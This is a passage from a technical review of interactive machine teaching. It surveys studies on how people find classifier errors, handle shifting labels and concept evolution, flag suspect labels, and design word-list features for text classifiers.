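Chen and colleagues tested the display on a deliberately damaged classifier for cooking pages. They removed 25 of its 37 word lists and cut each remaining list to a single entry. They then removed the training pages it got wrong. It classified all 309 remaining training pages correctly but scored only 75.8% on test pages. It misclassified 943 of 3,691 unlabelled pages.

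To identify feature blindness, the researchers ran Meek's add-and-retrain test on each of these pages, and 886 were still misclassified. This count may be too high, because a page misclassified due to a learner error can also still be misclassified after the test.

Sixteen employees of a large software company each spent about 20 minutes looking for errors and found 41 on average. Fifteen found blindness errors at a higher rate than any of the automatic methods, which included random and uncertainty sampling. Of the pages that uncertainty sampling picked, 47.8% were errors, but only 8.7% were blindness errors. Since blindness errors made up 24% of the whole pool, random sampling should find them nearly three times as often. The 8.7% represents only about four errors in a sample of about 50 pages, but a lower rate than random sampling is consistent with the orchid example.

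For 12 of the 16 participants, the classifier was wrong more often on pages whose predictions contradicted the nearest anchors than on pages in general. But these pages accounted for only 13% of all errors on average, so a display with no misplaced dots does not show that the classifier is right.

The results for accuracy were less favourable. The researchers restored the 37 word lists, added each participant's pages to the training set and retrained. All 16 participants' classifiers beat the one trained on pages from uncertainty sampling, but only three beat those trained on random pages. Half the pool was about cooking, so random sampling worked far better than it would for a rare concept. The test set also couldn't measure the benefit of every discovery. For example, it had no insect recipes, although the pool did.

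Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) extended the tool in a longer paper, also called *AnchorViz*. In the new version, people could define anchors with word lists and use the same lists as features. Fourteen people each spent 20 minutes building a classifier with it and 20 minutes building another with a tool that offered uncertainty sampling and keyword search. The topics were cars and gun politics, and the data were old newsgroup messages.

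| Topic | Tool | Average labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | AnchorViz | 25 | 79% |
| Cars | Uncertainty and keywords | 36 | 79% |
| Gun politics | AnchorViz | 27 | 69% |
| Gun politics | Uncertainty and keywords | 48 | 68% |

People using AnchorViz therefore reached about the same accuracy with fewer labels. Eight of the 14 participants preferred it, two preferred the other tool and four had no preference. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance, because the group was small and the tools differed in several ways. The study is also weak evidence about errors the classifier makes confidently, because this version showed only the 100 messages the classifier was least sure about.

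Everyone in both studies had at least taken a course in machine learning, so people without that training might find the display harder to read. Even some of these participants misread it. One put two anchors on top of each other to merge their concepts, but this only made the anchors pull harder.

### Asking many people

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search for these errors into a paid game. Online workers submitted web pages that they expected a classifier to get wrong, and trusted judges checked the submissions. Workers earned up to 50 cents for each error, and the payment was higher when the classifier was more confident. The game was played against one classifier for hate speech and another for adult content.

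At first, the players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech, because these were the easiest errors to find. The researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that it missed, so they split the game into two tasks. In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech were errors, compared with 9% in an ordinary check that sampled evenly across levels of confidence. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the players found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

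The comparison favours the players because they saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. The pages they discarded don't count, whereas the ordinary check counts every page someone read. A second result is more useful to a teacher. A model trained on some of the players' errors did well on the rest, which suggests that the errors formed patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the ordinary check, and a model trained on those did poorly on the players' errors, so the two methods were finding different problems.

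People can also help explain errors that someone has already found. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, used a classifier that decides with more than 99% accuracy whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. They showed crowd workers some of its mistakes, asked what might have caused them and collected 163 short reports. Ten AI practitioners then explored the reports in Deblinder, a display that places similar reports near each other. Seven suspected that glasses with thin, clear or no rims caused errors, and five suspected tinted lenses.

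The researchers collected 673 new pictures to cover the most common suspicions. Adding these to the training data helped more than adding 644 general pictures of people with and without glasses, at almost every size of training set they tried. The reports alone could not confirm a suspicion, because they describe only failures, and the classifier might be right on most pictures of clear-rimmed glasses. Deblinder therefore has a search box for finding new pictures of the suspected kind and testing the classifier on them.

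In *ESCAPE*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured how many such patterns people notice. They skewed the training pictures for a classifier of cats and dogs so that, for example, cages appeared with cats and grass with dogs. Eleven people used the ESCAPE display, and 11 others had only a table of error counts and a list of pictures. Eight ESCAPE users noticed the cages and seven noticed the grass. In the other group, two people noticed the cages and one noticed the grass. Most of the patterns people named were real (a precision of 0.75), but they missed more than half of those present (a recall of 0.39). All 22 participants had experience with machine learning or statistics.

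In these experiments, Deblinder and ESCAPE both started from labelled pictures, so the errors were already known. They would help a teacher work out what a dozen known errors have in common, but not find errors in the first place.

### Letting software propose the tests

Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, studied a situation much closer to the gardener's. Only the owner of a mailbox can say whether a message is in the right folder, and earlier research suggested that the owner may not be willing to check even ten messages. The researchers therefore ranked unlabelled messages so that likely errors came first. With their best methods, 80% of the messages in a list of 5 to 25 were misclassified, even when the classifier was right 80% of the time. In a random list, about 20% would have been misclassified. Two of the methods also found errors that the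 classifier had made with high confidence.

In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, these rankings also helped real users find more errors in a short time. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistants Mistakes*, an earlier study of the same kind of testing, reports that users assessed an average of 117 messages in ten minutes and found mistakes more effectively than people who tested without a system.

A language model can also write new examples. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) describe in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, the language model proposes sentences that might cause an error. The user checks and sorts them, which guides the next round of proposals. After finding enough errors, the user has the classifier retrained and starts again. In experiments on eight tasks, with experts and non-experts, AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding errors.

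*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) presents a later version, AdaTest++, which keeps the tests in a tree of topics and adds a "Not sure" button. In one example, a user tests a classifier that labels sentences positive or negative. Under "Profession", they have opened a topic for sanitation work and collected six sentences, four of which the classifier wrongly labels negative. After seeing the first error, a person might not think to try other sanitation jobs, but the language model can suggest them in seconds. It can also suggest sentences that nobody would ever write, so the user has to judge both whether the classifier is wrong and whether the error matters.

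Even a long search with such a tool can miss many errors. Ribeiro and Lundberg used AdaTest to repair a classifier that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They worked on six concepts until new failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes CoDev, a tool that trains a separate model for a single concept and looks for sentences on which that model and the main classifier disagree. CoDev then quickly found about five more kinds of error for each of the six concepts. When a search stops producing errors, the team can't tell whether the classifier has improved or the method can't find the errors that remain.

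### Mistakes in choosing examples

A common teaching bug at this stage is to search only for what comes to mind. In the second AnchorViz study, only one of the 14 participants thought of a new concept from memory alone, which was "DMV" (the American office that registers vehicles) for the cars classifier. The others took their ideas from messages they were reading. One participant said of keyword search, "I don't know what I'd wanna search for."

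When a teacher has this bug, search after search returns pages the classifier already gets right. Reading random pages can help, even though they contain few errors, because they supply words to search for next. AnchorViz offers another source when its anchors are word lists, because pages that contain none of the listed words stay in the middle of the circle. Some participants made anchors from these pages to see what else was there.

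Another mistake is to keep using one method after it has stopped finding errors. An AnchorViz user complained of being stuck in "a local optimum where everything seems to be working right" and wanted to switch to uncertainty sampling for a while. Results from the hate-speech game support switching methods, since its players found very different errors from those the ordinary check found. None of these studies compared different mixes of methods, so a teacher has little evidence for deciding when to switch.

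Teachers can also fail to collect difficult negatives, pages that resemble the concept but fall outside it. If every negative page is like the football report, the word "garden" alone may separate the training set perfectly. The teacher then sees no training errors that would show the need for a feature for botanical gardens or furniture catalogues.

For their second study, Suh and colleagues followed the advice of experienced users and began each classifier with five positive messages that contained a keyword such as "cars" and five negative messages that did not. This is an easy way to get a first classifier running, but a teacher who keeps choosing examples this way will end up with a classifier that only detects the keyword.

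A teacher who looks for difficult negatives can find them fairly easily. Many are among the pages the classifier scores highest. Others turn up in a search for words related to the concept. Suh and colleagues imagine a student teaching a classifier to find posts about guns. The student searches for words such as "shoot" and gets several posts about photography.

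## Correcting labels when the concept changes

A search for errors also turns up pages where the classifier's answer looks better than the label. In the 2017 loop, the teacher is supposed to correct a wrong label, which works well if the label was a slip. But if the teacher's idea of gardening has changed since they labeled the page, many other labels probably reflect the old idea too, and correcting only one makes it inconsistent with the rest.

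### Slips, ambiguous pages and outdated labels

A slip is a label the teacher would always have considered wrong, such as "gardening" on a football report because the teacher clicked the wrong button. Slips are scattered through the training set, and similar pages have the right label. The teacher recognises a slip on sight and corrects it without having to change anything else.

Other pages are inherently ambiguous. For example, the home page of a shop that sells both barbecues and tulip bulbs may have no correct label. The teacher hesitates over such a page and may label it differently on different days. Switching the label back and forth doesn't help, so the teacher needs a rule for mixed shops or a way to leave the page out.

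An outdated label fits the teacher's earlier idea of the concept but not the current one. Outdated labels come in groups, and those in a group concern one kind of page, date from before the change, and are all wrong in the same direction. Meek's scheme classifies both outdated labels and slips as mislabeling errors.

A tool can help to separate these cases by showing the teacher some old pages again, unannounced. Suppose b pages change from yes to no and c pages change from no to yes. McNemar's test, a standard check for a one-sided shift, computes

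(b − c)² / (b + c).

If changes in either direction are equally likely, the result exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. Forty changes that split 21 to 19 give 0.1, as would be expected from slips and ambiguous pages. A split of 30 to 10 gives 10, so the teacher's criterion has probably changed.

Detecting a shift in how someone applies a label takes a fair number of repeated labels. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two people labelled passages, using "annoying" as one of the labels. They unknowingly labelled 80 of the passages twice. The first person gave 61 the same label both times, changed three to "annoying" and changed four from "annoying" to another label. The second gave 67 the same label and changed only two to "annoying" and none from it, which is too few to tell a shift from chance. However, the second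 person had worked on two days, and the share of passages from 2026 papers that they labelled "annoying" rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second.

That comparison works because the passages came in random order. A gardening teacher who searches for "balcony" in the morning and "stadium" in the afternoon will see the share of positive labels swing even if their criterion stays the same, so they need the repeats.

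Speed can be an unreliable sign of carelessness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled tweets in batches. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of the speed-up came early, while they still agreed with each other as much as before. Agreement dropped most sharply later, when their speed had levelled off. By then they had also begun to give the same label many times in a row.

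The tool itself can make people careless. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which a robot chose its own examples and kept asking people about them. Some participants said they had started to "lose track of what they were teaching". Uncertainty sampling puts a teacher in a similar position, because the classifier chooses which examples the teacher labels.

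### How much teachers change their minds

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014), Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues introduced the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a concept while they label. To find out how common this is, they asked nine machine-learning experts to label the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that, on average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, changing about 37 of the 200. For six of the nine, the shift was significant on a test of symmetry like the one above.

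These nine people knew what inconsistent labels do to a classifier, so that knowledge evidently doesn't prevent the problem. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is among people without machine-learning training, such as gardeners or paralegals.

People also changed their labels in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with a harder task. Twenty-five people, including psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, marked which of 20 social influence techniques appeared in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then another 174 or 175 over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. Many of their answers differed from the first time.

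The researchers interpret these changes as growing competence. In the second round people wrote more detailed comments, and the experts also listed more consequences of giving in to the influence. If that is right, a teacher's later labels deserve more trust than the early ones. But the dialogues had no known correct labels to compare against, and although people changed many of their own labels, agreement between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

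People can also change a concept to fit what a classifier learns easily. Amershi and colleagues describe students who used the Wekinator system to train gesture-controlled musical instruments, some of whom changed their goals to suit what the system could learn. That is harmless when the instrument is their own, but a paralegal who gradually stops counting handwritten contracts as contracts, because the classifier keeps missing them, has changed a concept that belongs to the client. People who review a language model's output can shift their criteria too.

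### Structured labelling

In ordinary labelling, a person puts each item in one of two categories, such as "cat" and "not cat". Kulesza and colleagues let people make groups within each category and tag them. Amershi's example has groups for lions, cat posters and blogs. People can move, merge or split groups at any time, so they can apply a decision about lions to fifty items in one move.

A second version also shows the person similar items and recommends a group for each new one. The inventors' patent, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes how the software can measure a new item's similarity to each group or to single items, for example by comparing their words and giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The software can also propose a description for a group from search terms associated with its items.

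Kulesza and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary labelling. People who had groups labelled more consistently, revised their labels significantly more often, and preferred the method. The extra revisions are probably a good sign, because a person who can see a group tagged "lions" in one category notices when they are about to put a lion in the other.

Consistency is a limited measure, though, because a teacher can label every seed catalogue the same way and still be wrong. Grouping also takes time. Suppose it adds three seconds to each of 2,000 pages, or 100 minutes in total. Rereading a group of 400 pages at 15 seconds each would also take 100 minutes. On these assumed figures, grouping wastes time if the teacher never changes their mind, breaks even if they change it once about a group that large, and saves time if they do so twice.

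### Four hundred botanical gardens

Suppose the gardening teacher has labelled 2,000 pages, including 400 visitor pages for botanical gardens that they marked as positive. The teacher then decides that these are not gardening pages.

With single labels, the teacher first has to find the pages about botanical gardens, because the training set records them only as "gardening". A search for "botanical garden" will miss some pages about arboretums. The teacher then has to open and relabel each page, and may well stop partway. If they stop after 150 pages, the other 250 labels become mislabeling errors, even though they were correct when the teacher made them.

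In this half-finished state, the learner receives 150 visitor pages labelled "no" and 250 very similar pages labelled "yes", and can't fit both. If the teacher assumes that the labels are right, they will follow the loop and try to write a word list that separates the two sets. No sensible list exists, because the only real difference between the pages is when the teacher labelled them.

With a "botanical garden" group, the teacher changes one relation in the schema, from "every botanical-garden page is a gardening page" to "no botanical-garden page is a gardening page". The software then works out the 400 new labels. Simard and colleagues point out that this edit takes the same time however many pages are in the group, that the teacher can reverse it, and that it leaves a record of the decision for the teacher's colleagues. They also concede that the sub-groups benefit only the teacher,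 not the learning algorithm.

One edit is enough only if it is right for every page in the group. Some botanical gardens publish pruning advice alongside their opening hours, and the teacher may still want those pages to count. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes that software relabel the records whose labels are clear under the new definition and send people only the doubtful ones, starting with those that are hardest to infer and most typical of the rest. If 60 of the 400 pages contain growing advice, the teacher reads those 60 and the software relabels the other 340.

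Groups also help only when the teacher changes their mind about whole groups. If the teacher later decides that indoor plants don't count, but never grouped indoor and outdoor pages separately, they have to search page by page again. Nobody can foresee every such division, but hesitating over a page is a reasonable cue to start a group.

### "Decide later" and "don't care"

A teacher who can't decide how to label a page may expect to know later, after seeing more pages like it, or may have concluded that the page is ambiguous and either label would do.

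Simard and colleagues let the teacher postpone a decision with an "undecided" label, which they consider important because the concept may still be changing in the teacher's head. The teacher can also mark ambiguous patterns as "don't care", to avoid spending time on them or adding features for them. The researchers' method assumes that some classifier can get every label right, and leaving out the ambiguous patterns keeps them from breaking this assumption.

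Excluded pages tend to be left out of the tests as well, which can make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose the teacher sets aside 80 of 1,000 test pages, and the classifier gets 874 of the other 920 right, or 95%. If the 80 turn out to matter and the classifier gets half of them right, its true accuracy is 91%. Once in use, the classifier will label such pages whether or not the teacher cared about them.

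Researchers do this too. To test language models, Markiewicz and colleagues took as correct the techniques that at least three of five people had marked, and removed the dialogues where this produced no consensus, which cut the test set from 871 dialogues to 800. This is reasonable for comparing early labels with late ones, but the scores then describe only the dialogues on which people agreed.

"Undecided" in the 2017 scheme covers both postponing and ignoring, so a list of undecided pages doesn't show which still need an answer. A tool could let the teacher record the reason with one extra click. The teacher could then review the postponed pages before each release, and count how the classifier answers the ambiguous ones without necessarily scoring those answers. The teacher can also check the pages for a shared subject. If thirty undecided pages are all about seed-swapping, that part of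 the concept probably needs a rule.

### When several people label

Two gardeners can disagree about hundreds of pages without either making a mistake, if only one of them counts botanical gardens as part of the topic. To detect this, the tool must first check each person's consistency by showing them some pages again without telling them. Someone who labels the repeated pages the same way but disagrees with a colleague about one kind of page is using a different concept. A majority vote would then make each page's label depend on who happened to be labeling.

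Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, address this problem for crowd workers, who label items online for pay. They argue that complete guidelines are often too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple, and that the usual quality checks can reject honest work. They propose instead using the workers' own groupings to find where the concept is unclear, and deciding afterwards which groups belong to it. This is similar to structured labelling, except that other people make the groups.

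Park (2024) gave 16 machine-learning practitioners a tool that collects labels invented by crowd workers. The practitioners used these labels to find conflicts and edge cases in their own set of labels. A teacher working alone could get some of the same benefit by asking two colleagues to label fifty pages and reading only the pages where the three disagree.

Discussing labels as a group can also help. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), people who discussed online comments as they labelled them agreed with each other more than crowd workers had on a conventional labelling job of similar size. They also reported that their understanding of the concepts kept changing as they worked. The higher agreement is only modest evidence of better labels, because the two jobs differed in other ways and discussion can lead a group to share a mistake.

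### Software that flags suspect labels

The simplest automatic check trains a classifier on part of the labels, predicts the rest, and flags the labels that the classifier finds unlikely. Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, use a related method for pictures. For each class they train a small network that compresses a numerical description of a picture and then rebuilds it. A network trained on cats is good at rebuilding cats. For a picture with label c, they compute

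χ = (rebuilding error of the network for class c) / (smallest rebuilding error of any other class's network).

A χ above 1 means that another class fits the picture better than its label. If the "dog" network rebuilds a picture labelled "dog" with an error of 0.6 and the "cat" network rebuilds it with an error of 0.4, χ is 1.5 and the label looks suspect. But pictures with high values often lie near the border between two classes, where a correctly labelled picture can also have a χ above 1.

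The check also flags correct labels on rare cases, for a similar reason. The gardening classifier can't distinguish the page about orchids from a football report. If the teacher correctly labels the orchid page "gardening" and then gives a football report the same label by mistake, the classifier assigns both labels the same low probability, so the check ranks them as equally suspicious.

Accepting the flag on the orchid page and changing its label to "not gardening" would do lasting damage, because the classifier would fit the training set again and the teacher would lose the only visible sign that a feature is missing.

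Comparing labels with the classifier's predictions can fail to reveal outdated labels. If all 400 pages about botanical gardens are still labeled "gardening", the classifier learns to predict that label, and none of the pages looks suspect. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, warn that checks of this kind miss errors that the model and the people share. If the teacher has relabeled only 150 of the 400 pages, and the pages are similar, the check can flag the corrected labels as errors because the classifier learns the old label from the other 250.

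The share of flagged labels that are actually wrong varies. Most of the labels that all of Guo's classifiers rejected were wrong, as were nearly all of those that Li and colleagues' gradient method flagged.

Peters and colleagues got much lower rates in routine commercial work. They used 42,611 expert-audited ratings of search results for music, video and apps. Their model estimates whether a rating is wrong, but not what it should be, from information such as the rater's recent error rate and the time spent on the task. Time spent was useful here, with 751 raters, although it had shown little in the tweet study with three. The precision they report, 0.54 to 0.56, is an average over flagged and unflagged ratings. Combined with their figures for accuracy and recall, it implies that roughly one flagged rating in six was wrong, compared with about one in ten of all ratings. Even so, checking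 the most likely errors first made auditing 40% more efficient for music. A lone teacher would gain less, because much of the model's information came from raters' track records.

The share of flags that are justified also falls as the teacher corrects labels. A check might catch 70% of wrong labels and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. If 80 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it flags 56 of those and 92 correct ones, so 38% of its flags are justified. Once only 20 wrong labels remain, it flags 14 of them and 98 correct ones, so only about 13% are justified. A teacher who learned to trust the flags in the first round would therefore be wrong to trust them as much by the third.

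The teacher should read each flagged page before changing anything, ideally next to a few similar pages with their labels and dates. A flag on a correct label is still useful. If the teacher rereads the orchid page and keeps the label "gardening", they have learned that the classifier needs a word list with "bark", "misting" and "aerial roots" to classify it correctly.

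## Adding features to remove feature blindness

If the classifier makes a mistake on a training page even though the labels are right and the learner isn't at fault, the teacher has to change the features. For the orchid page, for example, the teacher needs to add a word list.

A new feature also solves the problem of the football report, the pruning guide and the furniture catalogue, which no cut-off on the count of "garden" can classify correctly. Suppose the teacher adds a feature that is 1 if a page contains shop words such as "basket" and "delivery", and 0 otherwise. The score

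(garden count) − 12 × (shop words) − 1

now separates the three pages.

| Page | "Garden" | Shop words | Gardening page? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football report | 0 | 0 | no | −1 |
| Pruning guide | 3 | 0 | yes | 2 |
| Furniture catalogue | 12 | 1 | no | −1 |

The teacher then finds a nursery's page on planting hedges, which mentions "garden" six times and ends by offering free delivery. It scores 6 − 12 − 1 = −7, but the teacher labels it as gardening. No weights fit all four pages. The weight on "garden" must be positive to fit the report and the guide. The catalogue has the same value for shop words as the nursery page and mentions "garden" more often, so it will always score higher.

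Here the teacher only needs to refine the second feature, not add a third. The refined feature counts the shop words, with nine in the catalogue and one on the nursery page. Then (garden count) − 2 × (shop words) − 1 is −1 for the report, 2 for the guide, −7 for the catalogue and 3 for the nursery page.

### Waiting for an error

In both repairs, the teacher changed the features only because the classifier could not fit a training page. Meek and colleagues call this error-driven featuring and compared it with open featuring, in which the teacher may add a feature or a labelled page at any time.

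They describe each set of features by three costs. The first is the number of features. The second is the smallest number of labelled pages from which the learner produces exactly the target concept, or infinity if no training set can achieve that. The third is the size of the smallest invalidation set, which proves that the features are insufficient, or infinity if they are sufficient. These are the costs for a linear learner and the four pages above.

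| Features | Number of features | Labels to specify the concept | Labels to prove the features insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Garden" count | 1 | infinite | 3 |
| "Garden" count, shop words present or absent | 2 | infinite | 4 |
| "Garden" count, shop-word count | 2 | 3 | infinite |

Meek and colleagues proved that the second cost is at most |F| + 1 for a linear learner with a sufficient set F of features. Their learner places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest pages on either side. With one feature, the boundary is a cut-off, and two labels fix it, one for the nearest page on each side. With two features, the pages are points in a plane. If one rubber band were stretched around the gardening pages and another around the rest, the boundary would run midway between the closest points of the two bands. Each closest point is either a page or lies between two pages on the band,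 so a few pages at the corners determine the boundary. The proof shows that |F| + 1 corners are always enough. In the example, these are the guide on one side and the report and the catalogue on the other, and the resulting boundary also classifies the nursery page correctly.

Under error-driven featuring, the teacher also needs labels to justify each new feature. If no smaller part of F would be sufficient, the limit is 2(|F| + 1) labels. Just before the teacher adds the last feature, the classifier has |F| − 1 features, and an invalidation set for these contains at most (|F| − 1) + 2 = |F| + 1 pages. The same pages also prove every earlier, smaller set insufficient, because a linear learner can ignore extra features by giving them a weight of zero. So |F| + 1 labels are enough to justify all the features, and another |F| + 1 specify the concept. For a classifier with five word lists, the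 limit is 12 labels under error-driven featuring and 6 under open featuring.

No such limit exists for one-nearest-neighbour, which labels a page like the most similar training page. Suppose 1,000 pages have a feature that is 1 if the page gives growing advice and 0 if it doesn't, and this happens to match the target concept exactly. Two labels are enough. The teacher then adds the page's length in words as a second feature. Suppose the shortest page has 100 words and is about gardening, the next has 200 and isn't, and so on, alternating in steps of 100. Differences in length are now so much larger than the difference in advice that each page is most similar to one next to it in length, which has the opposite label. The teacher has to label all 1,000 pages. A linear learner could give length a weight of zero and would need at most three labels.

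Error-driven featuring doesn't protect the teacher here. If the teacher's first feature is length, which differs for every page, one-nearest-neighbour never makes an error on the training set, so the rule never lets the teacher add the growing-advice feature that would reduce the number of labels needed from 1,000 to two. Meek and colleagues acknowledge that the rule blocks new features once the current ones are sufficient, even if a better one would save many labels. The rule therefore suits a learner with limited capacity, which makes errors on the training set when its features are poor.

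### What the ideal teacher knows

These limits assume a teacher who knows the target concept, the learner and every page the classifier might be given, and who never mislabels anything. Such a teacher can choose the three pages that determine a boundary, but a gardener can't, because they would first have to know where the boundary should be.

Meek and colleagues point out that an ideal teacher has no reason to wait for errors before adding features, since open featuring allows everything that error-driven featuring does and more. They expect waiting to help teachers who can't always tell whether a feature will improve the classifier, or who think of better features after seeing which pages conflict. They show mathematically that an ideal teacher loses little by waiting, but that result doesn't apply to teachers like these. They recommended experiments to find out whether real teachers benefit,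 but ran none.

The analysis also assumes that a fixed collection of teachable features is available. It counts each feature as one unit of effort, whether it is a list of months or a list of every word people use in a hobby. Suh and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect people to write exhaustive lists, especially for rare concepts. The teacher in the ICE test who had never heard of "clans" could have waited for an error, found a page about clans and still not understood why it belonged.

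### How people think of features

*FeatureInsight*, by Brooks, Lee and colleagues, presents a tool for people who are building word lists for a text classifier and want to see what the misclassified documents have in common. They tested showing a set of errors together instead of one at a time, because a feature suggested by a whole set may apply more widely. They also tested replacing the raw text with a visual summary that hides irrelevant detail.

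Combining the two ideas gave four versions of the tool. According to Amershi, who worked on it, the performance of people's classifiers differed significantly between the versions (p < .01), and visual summaries led to better features. Sets of errors helped only when people also had the summaries. People's preferences followed the same pattern. The need for summaries makes sense for web pages, because opening ten long pages at once gives a teacher more to read but no easier way to see what they share.

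In *Flock*, Cheng and Bernstein had paid online workers suggest the features. They first asked workers directly what would show whether a joke would be popular, and got answers such as "it makes me laugh". So their system instead shows a worker two examples, one from each class, without saying which is which. The worker guesses and then explains how to tell them apart. In early versions, workers saw the labels and only gave the reason, but they thought more deeply about the differences when they had to guess.

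For each task, Flock collects 300 such explanations for about $20. Software sorts them into 50 clusters. For about $15 more, other workers turn each cluster into a yes-or-no question, such as whether an encyclopedia article is well organised. The person building the classifier discards the questions they don't want. Workers then answer the remaining questions for every example, and a learning algorithm determines which answers matter.

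On six tasks, including spotting liars on video and telling Impressionist painters apart, classifiers that combined the workers' features with automatic ones were on average more than 10% better than both the workers' own direct guesses and classifiers with only standard automatic features. So people can often name useful evidence even when they judge it badly. But each answer costs three cents because three workers vote on it. Answering all 50 questions for 1,000 examples would cost $1,500, and each new example would cost another $1.50, whereas a gardener's word list takes effort to write but then costs nothing to run.

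Flock also has a form of error-driven featuring. When the classifier is a decision tree, Flock marks the end of any branch where the misclassified examples make up more than 2.5% of all the training examples. The user can then ask workers to compare only examples that end up there. A teacher working alone could use the guessing game by giving a colleague the visitor page and the pruning guide, asking which is about gardening, and writing down the reason.

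### Word lists that take account of context

*Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification* (Jandot, Simard and colleagues, 2016) compared a few word lists with the usual automatic method, which makes every word a separate feature. Each list is one feature, with the value log(1 + N) if a page contains N words from the list. All the words on a list count equally. This is efficient, because a teacher who has a list of instruments and labels a page about the piano also teaches the classifier about the cello. But one misleading word can spoil the list. For example, a list of months contains "May" and will match "May I help you".

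The logarithm increases the relative weight of stray matches. One match gives log 2, or about 0.69, and ten matches give log 11, or about 2.40, so one stray match counts for 29% as much as ten genuine ones. With a plain count, it would count for 10%.

Jandot and colleagues' remedy is to judge each word by its surroundings. For every position in a text, a second classifier uses the neighbouring words to estimate the probability that a word from the list belongs there. The neighbours form ten groups, starting with the single words immediately before and after and moving outwards in increasingly large blocks. The feature then counts the positions where the probability exceeds a threshold. The probability was 0.0052 for "May" in a sentence about Huguenots assembling on the Seine and 0.0018 for "may" in "as you may or may not have noticed". Both are tiny, but the teacher needs only their order,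 since a threshold between them keeps the month and drops the verb.

The same method suggests missing words. Given only January, February and March, it ranked eight of the other nine months first, followed by misspellings, abbreviations, "May", and months in German and French. For a list with "piano", "guitar", "sax" and "bass", its first suggestions included "bassoon", "cello" and "ibanez", a guitar brand that a teacher might not know.

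The researchers built classifiers for health and music pages, adding or refining a list whenever an error on the training set revealed feature blindness. The health classifier took 2.4 hours to build and used 27 lists, and the music classifier took 1.7 hours and used 24. For a fair comparison, they kept the lists but trained all the classifiers on a new set of 300 pages. AUC, the measure in the table, is the chance that a randomly chosen page on the topic scores higher than a randomly chosen page off the topic.

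| Features | Health: AUC | Health: accuracy | Music: AUC | Music: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word separately | 93.3% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Plain word lists | 86.4% | 96.5% | 94.1% | 97.2% |
| Lists with context | 95.1% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 97.4% |

Only about 4% of the test pages were on either topic, so a classifier that rejected every page would have been nearly 96% accurate. AUC is therefore more informative than accuracy here. Lists with context had a slightly higher AUC than thousands of separate words, even though the 300 training pages had been chosen to suit the classifier that used separate words. Plain lists did clearly worse on health.

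Lists are also easier to debug. The word-by-word classifiers still used nearly 7,000 words after the researchers had simplified them, and beyond the first hundred or so, nobody could predict what removing a word would do. The classifiers did much worse when the researchers limited them to as many words as the lists contained, which was fewer than 200. Teachers spent about 44% of their time on health and 31% of their time on music working on features, or roughly 2.3 minutes per list for health and 1.3 for music. These teachers were the researchers themselves, so a gardener with no experience of the tool would probably be slower.

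### Pointing to words

Highlighting a word in a text is easier than writing a list. In "feature labelling", a person says that a word is a sign of a class. In *End-User Feature Labeling via Locally Weighted Logistic Regression*, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) tested this with 43 people with no background in computer science. Each saw 24 messages, already sorted into newsgroups about computer hardware, things for sale, medicine and space. They had 12 minutes to highlight anything that would help a computer sort future messages, including phrases and combinations of words and punctuation that weren't yet features. On average they gave eight features for each class.

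The learner fits a separate classifier for each new message and gives more weight to the training messages that are similar to it. The highlighted words change how similarity is measured. If someone has marked "orbit" as a sign of space, a new message containing "orbit" counts as more similar to the labelled space messages and less similar to the others.

The highlights significantly improved the average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Ideal features, which software picked using the correct labels of the whole collection, produced a larger gain. The features that people invented added slightly to the gain from existing words. A competing method, which also gives the marked words extra weight, improved significantly only when it could use the invented features too.

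This is the section's most direct evidence that people without machine-learning training can supply useful features. But the study compared using the highlights with using the same 24 messages without them, and didn't test what people could have achieved by spending the 12 minutes labelling more messages. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a feature took about a fifth as long as labelling a document. At that rate, labelling the 32 features would have taken about as much effort as labelling six more messages. Feature labelling also helps most when there are few labels, and 24 is very few.

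### Can a teacher overfit?

A classifier overfits, or overtrains, when it relies on coincidences in its training pages. Suppose a teacher has labelled ten pages, five of them about gardening. A word that appears in half of all pages at random has one chance in 2^10, or 1,024, of appearing in exactly those five. If software tests 6,000 such words, it will find about six that separate the ten pages perfectly but have nothing to do with gardening.

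A gardener would never propose most of these words. Simard and colleagues claimed in 2017 that features chosen by a teacher are "immune to over-training". A year earlier, Jandot and colleagues had written more cautiously that such features are unlikely to cause overtraining because the teacher adds them only when necessary.

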